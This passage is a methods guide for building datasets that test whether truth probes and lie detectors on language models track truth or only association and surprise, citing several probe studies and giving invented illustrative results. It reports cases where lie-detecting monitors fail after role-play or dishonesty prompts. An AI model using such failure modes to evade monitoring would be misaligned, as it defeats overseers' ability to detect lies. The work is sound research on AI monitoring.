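A simpler approach is to have the model read false statements that pair associated entities, rather than produce them itself. The researcher would keep only the facts that the model states correctly in several wordings, then write false statements using other objects that the model links to the same subjects. If a model consistently gives Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, a low probe score for "Obama was born in Chicago" would be good evidence that the probe doesn't detect only association.

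### A two-by-two test

In ordinary datasets, the names in true statements are usually strongly associated, and those in false statements are usually weakly associated. To separate truth from association, a test set also needs false statements about strongly associated names and true statements about weakly associated ones.

The examples below are illustrative, and their scores come from an invented probe that adds 1 point for truth and 2 for a strong association.

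| | Strong association | Weak association |
|---|---|---|
| True | Barack Obama was born in Honolulu: 3 | Boris Johnson was born in New York: 1 |
| False | Barack Obama was born in Chicago: 2 | Barack Obama was born in Lisbon: 0 |

This probe would look perfect on an ordinary dataset, where mostly true statements scoring 3 would be compared with false ones scoring 0. It fails on the other two cells, where the false statement about Chicago scores higher than the true one about New York.

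The four averages also show how much each property contributes to the score. True statements score 1 higher than false ones in both columns (3 − 2 = 1 on the left and 1 − 0 = 1 on the right), and strong association scores 2 higher than weak association in both rows. If the effect of truth were large in one column and near zero in the other, the probe would be detecting truth only for some kinds of pairs, and a single average would hide this.

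A behavioural memory experiment shows why the two kinds of false item need separate scores. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine attention with a recurrent memory, a running summary of the text. It gave them lists of 8 to 10 words and asked whether a particular word had been in the list. When the word had not been in the list, it was either closely associated with the listed words or unrelated to them.

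When only the recurrent memory was available, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly answered "yes" for 87% of the associated words. This model and two of the other three tested did so for at most 10% of unrelated words, so a test with only unrelated words would have made this memory look quite reliable. The fourth model, Falcon-H1-7B, wrongly accepted 18% of unrelated words, so association alone does not explain its errors.

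To fill the four cells, a researcher needs a measure of association that doesn't depend on the relation being tested. One option is

A(s, o) = log p(o | s) − log p(o),

where p(o | s) is the probability of the object after a neutral prompt that names the subject, such as "An article about Barack Obama also mentions the city of", and p(o) is its probability after the same prompt without the name. Subtracting the second term prevents common names from counting as strongly associated with everyone. The researcher should also measure the probability of each full statement, since a weakly associated object will often make the sentence surprising as well.

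The wording of a statement can reveal whether it is true even after obvious links between subject and object are removed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds a truth dataset from 37 relations by pairing each subject with its true object and with a false one taken from another subject. It drops pairs in which the subject and object share a word, because the shared word would give away the answer. In one of the remaining test pairs, the original language of the Indian film *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is given as Hindi in the true statement and Korean in the false one. The title is in Hindi, so a model could reject Korean without having learned anything about the film.

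Association can be removed completely by changing the relation instead of the object. Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, which gives four statements:

- Mozart was born in Salzburg (true)
- Mozart was born in Vienna (false)
- Mozart died in Vienna (true)
- Mozart died in Salzburg (false)

Mozart and Salzburg appear together once in a true statement and once in a false one, and so do Mozart and Vienna. A classifier given only the subject and object therefore cannot beat chance. The method balances pairs of names across true and false statements, as an object swap does for single objects. Birth and death suit this method because each person has only one place of each, so swapping the two places always produces false statements if the places differ.

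The relation and object together can still leak the label. People often move from small towns to large cities, so "died in Vienna" may be true more often than "died in Salzburg" in the dataset. Adding people who moved the other way balances this, and training a classifier on the statements with the subject removed can test whether the leak is gone.

Some evidence suggests that truth probes detect more than plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were considered false even then. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. Since the claims people once believed sound plausible, a truth probe that relied heavily on plausibility should have pointed partly in the same direction. But plausibility to people of another era is a rough substitute for association between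 particular names, and measuring that association directly would require statements in all four cells.

### Statements about invented entities

A model can't have learned associations for names that don't exist. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used this to study how firmly probes separate true statements from others. They took Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, including those with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They added statements about well-known fictional entities, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

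They measured the distance between the activations of true statements and those of every other type of statement in 16 models. The distances below are averages over the models.

| Distance from true statements to | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Statements with invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Statements about fictional entities | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

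Statements with invented names therefore lie close to ordinary true and false statements, though they are somewhat further from the true statements than the false statements are. Statements about fictional entities are much further away, even though many of those entities probably appeared in the models' training data. One reason may be that fiction has its own vocabulary and style, while the invented names imitate the spelling of real ones.

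Dies and colleagues then relabeled the statements with invented names as true, retrained the probe, and measured what share of its judgments of other statements changed. The share was 4.8% for cities, 12.2% for drugs, and 40.6% for word meanings. For word meanings, the retrained probe rejected almost half the statements that the original one had classified as true. Labeling fictional statements as true changed far fewer judgments, about 1% for cities and drugs and less than 10% for word meanings.

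They interpret this as a weakness in how models represent truth, especially for unfamiliar content. Group size may explain some of the differences between topics. The word dataset has 3,500 statements with invented words and only 2,469 true ones, so statements with invented words made up most of the "true" class after the relabeling. Group size cannot explain all of the differences, because the drug dataset has about three true statements for each one with an invented name, yet more of its judgments changed than in the city dataset, where invented names are more common.

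Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the same three topics to test whether a probe's judgment stays the same when the model reads another statement first. They wrote sentences of the form "Given x, P", where the probe classifies P as true and does not classify x as false. In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical judgment about a city stayed the same for 88% of the added statements, compared with 71% for drugs and 74% for word meanings. City statements, which many truth probes rely on, therefore seem unusually stable.

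Neither paper shows whether ordinary probes detect association, but invented names could help test that too. A probe that responds to a strong link between subject and object should score "Norminsk is located in Jamoates" low, like a false statement, while one that responds to a mismatch should score it high, like a true statement. In the toy model, an unknown subject retrieves no object and an unknown object retrieves no subject, so ζ would presumably be zero, as it is for a true pair.

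Testing a two-class probe trained only on real names on statements with invented names could distinguish these possibilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such probes often label these statements as true or false with high confidence. If the label is usually "false", the probe probably depends on recognising a link. If it is usually "true", the probe probably depends on detecting a conflict, and it may label as true any claim about which the model has learned nothing.

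## Building and checking a dataset step by step

When false statements are made by swapping one country for another, a probe that relies on association or surprise can score as well as one that detects truth. To tell these probes apart, a researcher needs to test them on several kinds of false statements about the same cities, so that little else changes between tests.

### Choosing the cities

The researcher should first decide what the probe is for, because this determines the labels. Labels should match the model's beliefs if the probe is for catching lies, or a reference source such as an atlas if it is for checking facts. In their tests of lie detectors, von Klinski and colleagues avoid conflicts between the two by sampling five answers to each question and discarding questions that the model gets wrong.

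Even if all five answers must be right, some poorly known facts will pass. A city the model places correctly 70% of the time passes with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten answers, this falls to about 3%.

The purpose also determines the format. For Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on plain-text statements about cities and Spanish words, and another on the same statements presented as a chat assistant's answers. They tested both on true and false answers placed after a prompt telling the model to play a character such as a flat-earther. The plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.61 and the chat probe 0.89. The probes also read different tokens, which may explain part of the gap, but a probe for monitoring a chatbot should be trained on text that looks like a chatbot's answers.

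Each city also needs exactly one correct country. Even after filtering, Marks and Tegmark's dataset includes the statement that Sevastopol is in Ukraine. Most countries recognise the city as Ukrainian, but Russia annexed it in 2014, and many texts place it in Russia. Dropping disputed cities is safer than choosing a label for them.

### Several falsehoods for each city

The table shows four kinds of falsehood about Tijuana, a Mexican city on the U.S. border. Each comes from a swap with another city, which keeps the countries balanced.

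| Kind of falsehood | Statement about Tijuana | Statement about the other city |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Tijuana is in Japan | Osaka is in Mexico |
| Near miss | Tijuana is in Guatemala | Quetzaltenango is in Mexico |
| Associated error | Tijuana is in the United States | Tucson is in Mexico |
| Probable falsehood | Tijuana is in Japan, after a prompt that makes false answers likely | Osaka is in Mexico, after the same prompt |

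Guatemala resembles the right answer, while the United States is closely linked to Tijuana itself. The researcher should check this difference with the association score from the previous section. If Guatemala also scored high for Tijuana, the near miss and the associated error would test the same thing.

Probable falsehoods are hard to find for well-known cities, because a model assigns most of the probability to the right country. Von Klinski and colleagues solve this with a prompt that contains example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. For the next question, the model then assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one. The true statements about cities need the same prompt, and the researcher should keep only the pairs in which the false answer is more probable.

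Each kind of falsehood has its own test set, with one true and one false statement per city. Pooling one true statement with three false ones would let a classifier score 75% by always answering "false".

The next step is to look for accidental truths, which are more common among close and associated answers. For example, Tucson may be a safer partner for Tijuana than San Diego, because Mexico has small places called San Diego and "San Diego is in Mexico" can be read as true. Checking against a list of place names catches such cases, and a person should then check a separate random sample of the remaining statements for each kind of falsehood. If the checker finds no accidental truths in a sample of 300, the real rate for that kind is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a clean sample only about 5% of the time.

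### Splitting the data and running the baselines

All statements about Tijuana, including negations and versions with a prompt, belong in the same group. If the researcher divides the countries into groups before making any exchanges, partner cities stay together too. The researcher needs three groups: one for training the probe, one for choosing its layer and threshold, and one for the final test.

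Four baselines then show whether a classifier can predict the labels without the model's activations. Each should use the same split as the probe.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a score above chance means | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | "Guatemala" | Some countries are more common in one class | The exchange of countries |
| Subject only | "Tijuana" | Some cities are more common in one class | The pairing of true and false statements |
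| Whole text | "Tijuana is in Guatemala" | Wording or spelling predicts the label | The template, or the choice of cities and false countries |
| Log probability | The probability of the statement under the probed model | Surprise can separate the classes | The choice of false countries |

A score counts as above chance only if it exceeds 50% by more than sampling noise, about three percentage points with 1,000 test statements and seven with 200. If the object-only or subject-only baseline falls clearly below chance, the random split has probably given the training and test sets opposite imbalances, and the researcher should redo the split.

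The whole-text baseline should be too simple to store facts about cities, but it can still learn from spelling. For example, many Indian cities have names ending in "-pur", so a classifier that combines the letters of the city with the country could label "Jaipur is in Peru" as false without storing any facts about Jaipur. Choosing countries where similar city names are common for the false statements makes this shortcut less useful.

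Log probability will almost always beat chance on swaps, so the probe should beat its score there. If log probability also separates near misses from true statements well, the researcher can look for more probable wrong countries. Log probability should score below 50% on the probable falsehoods.

A model with random weights is another useful control. Bao and colleagues tested one on only about 49 statements, which gave their AUROCs a standard error of about 0.08, so even the highest, 0.58, is consistent with chance.

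### Training on one kind of falsehood and testing on the others

The main check is to train a probe on statements made with one construction method and test it on statements made with each of the others. The table below shows invented results of this check for three models, and includes a second probe for each model to help explain them.

| Model | Falsehoods in training | Swaps | Near misses | Associated errors | Probable falsehoods |
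|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swaps | 96% | 88% | 53% | 91% |
| A | Associated errors | 90% | 86% | 89% | 87% |
| B | Swaps | 95% | 87% | 84% | 24% |
| B | Swaps and probable falsehoods | 92% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| C | Swaps | 95% | 61% | 90% | 92% |
| C | Near misses | 83% | 63% | 80% | 81% |

For model A, the probe trained on swaps scores near chance on associated errors. It cannot reliably distinguish "Tijuana is in the United States" from "Tijuana is in Mexico", which suggests that it detects association. Training on associated errors raises the score to 89%, so the activations contain the information that the original probe did not detect.

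For model B, the probe trained on swaps does well on everything except probable falsehoods, where it scores far below chance. This suggests that the probe detects how surprising a statement is rather than whether it is false. The prompt could also be responsible, because its scoring rule rewards the false answers. Negated statements don't need such a prompt, so they can help distinguish between the two explanations. Adding probable falsehoods to the training data largely fixes the problem.

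For model C, the low score on near misses may reflect missing knowledge. Training on near misses barely helps, so the activations may encode only that Tijuana is somewhere in Latin America. The researcher should repeat the knowledge check with a direct choice between Mexico and Guatemala. If the model chooses correctly every time, the information may be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

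Von Klinski and colleagues used a remedy like the one for model B. They added yes-or-no questions to the chat probe's training data, along with an instruction to answer wrongly, and labeled both answers by whether they were correct. The model put over 99% of the two answers' combined probability on the wrong one. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on answers after the role-playing prompts, compared with 0.89 for the earlier chat probe. They also added a third topic, element symbols, so the new questions may not account for the whole gain.

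A lie detector can score well on every test and still rely on a cue that none of them covers. Another detector, applied to Gemma 4 31B, scored almost perfectly on von Klinski and colleagues' tests for likelihood, instruction-following and a character's beliefs, but its AUROC was only 0.17 on answers given after role-playing prompts.

The choice of layer can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on city statements separates true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward. On negated city statements, its AUROC is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and it does well only from the middle layers onward. Picking the earliest layer with the best score on ordinary statements could therefore give a probe that fails on negation. Testing layers on a kind of falsehood that isn't in the training data reduces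 this risk, but at least one other kind should be left out of the choice of layer.

The researcher can also compare two probes directly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured the similarity of two probe directions w₁ and w₂ as

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another far better than ordinary cosine similarity did (R² of 0.98 against 0.56). That makes sense, because a probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe must rank the statements in much the same way. Two probes trained on swaps and near misses may therefore be nearly equivalent in practice even if the angle between their directions is large.

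### How many statements the comparison needs

Small test sets can produce any of these patterns by chance. The number of statements needed in each of two independent test sets, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For 80% and 75%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 statements in each set.

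Using the same true statements in the swap and near-miss sets reduces the number of statements needed. A probe with a fixed threshold labels these statements identically in both sets, so any difference in accuracy comes from the false statements. An overall drop of five points is therefore a drop of ten points on the false half. If accuracy on that half falls from 80% to 70%, about 290 false statements of each kind are enough to detect the drop.

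Marks and Tegmark's dataset covers 748 cities, so a list of that size could supply both training and test data for swaps. There will be fewer associated errors, since not every city has a close link with a foreign country.

A table with many cells also increases the chance of a false positive. If a researcher makes nine independent comparisons and there are no real differences, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore retest any surprising result on new cities.

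### Published transfer tests

No published study seems to have run the full comparison on a single set of facts. Researchers have tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on, but most of these tests either keep the same construction method or change something else along with it.

| Test | Does the construction method change? | What else changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servedio and colleagues: random substitution to near misses | Yes | Filter for known facts, mix of properties | Accuracy of 0.74, against 0.83 on random substitution |
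| Marks and Tegmark: number comparisons to Spanish translations | Yes | Topic and template | Accuracy above 95% in the 13B and 70B models |
| von Klinski and colleagues: plain statements to answers after misleading examples | Yes, the prompt makes false answers probable | Format and prompt | AUROC of 0.98 |
| Bao and colleagues: affirmative to negated statements | No | Grammar | Better than chance on none to all of six topics, depending on the model |
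| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*: plain text to chat format | No | Format | AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B |
| Ying and colleagues: one type of truth to another | Mostly no | Topic and type of truth | Good transfer among all five types |

Servedio and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed, since they keep the same broad topics and source tables, but they report only half of it. They tested probes trained on random substitutions and probes trained on near misses, both on near misses, but did not test the near-miss probes on random substitutions. That result would show whether a probe trained on near misses works on all falsehoods or only on difficult ones. They also found that the original probes did poorly on the model's own quiz answers, but this test changes the topic and wording as well.

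Von Klinski and colleagues' result is good evidence that their successful probe does not merely detect surprising text, because their prompt makes the false answers more probable than the true ones. That probe was trained on plain-text statements about cities and Spanish words, together with their negations. However, it failed their formatting test, which was the test for obedience, with a score of only 0.07.

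The results of Bao and colleagues' test are harder to interpret because the training and test statements concern the same facts. Their probes for Llama 2 7B failed to transfer to negated statements on all six topics, while those for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct succeeded on all six. The larger model may represent truth more consistently, but the probes may also have partly memorised the facts, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. Testing on facts left out of training would rule out memorisation.

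In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chat formatting shifted the probe's scores but left its direction usable. A fixed threshold could therefore give poor accuracy even though the probe still ranked true statements above false ones, so a transfer table should report AUROC alongside accuracy.

Ying and colleagues used five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true and false statements for the first four, with instructions to make the false ones plausible. We can therefore learn little about construction methods from probe transfer among these four, since any pattern in Gemini's writing could appear in all of them. The ethical statements came from an older dataset, so the good transfer to and from them is better evidence that the probes learned more than Gemini's style.

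Probes trained on these types of truth did poorly on another of their test sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for Llama 3.3 70B. This test set places statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset after a prompt instructing the model to pretend to be dishonest. Both the source of the falsehoods and the prompt differ from the training data. The prompt is more likely the cause, since probes often do well on Azaria and Mitchell's statements without it. Running the same statements without the prompt would test this.
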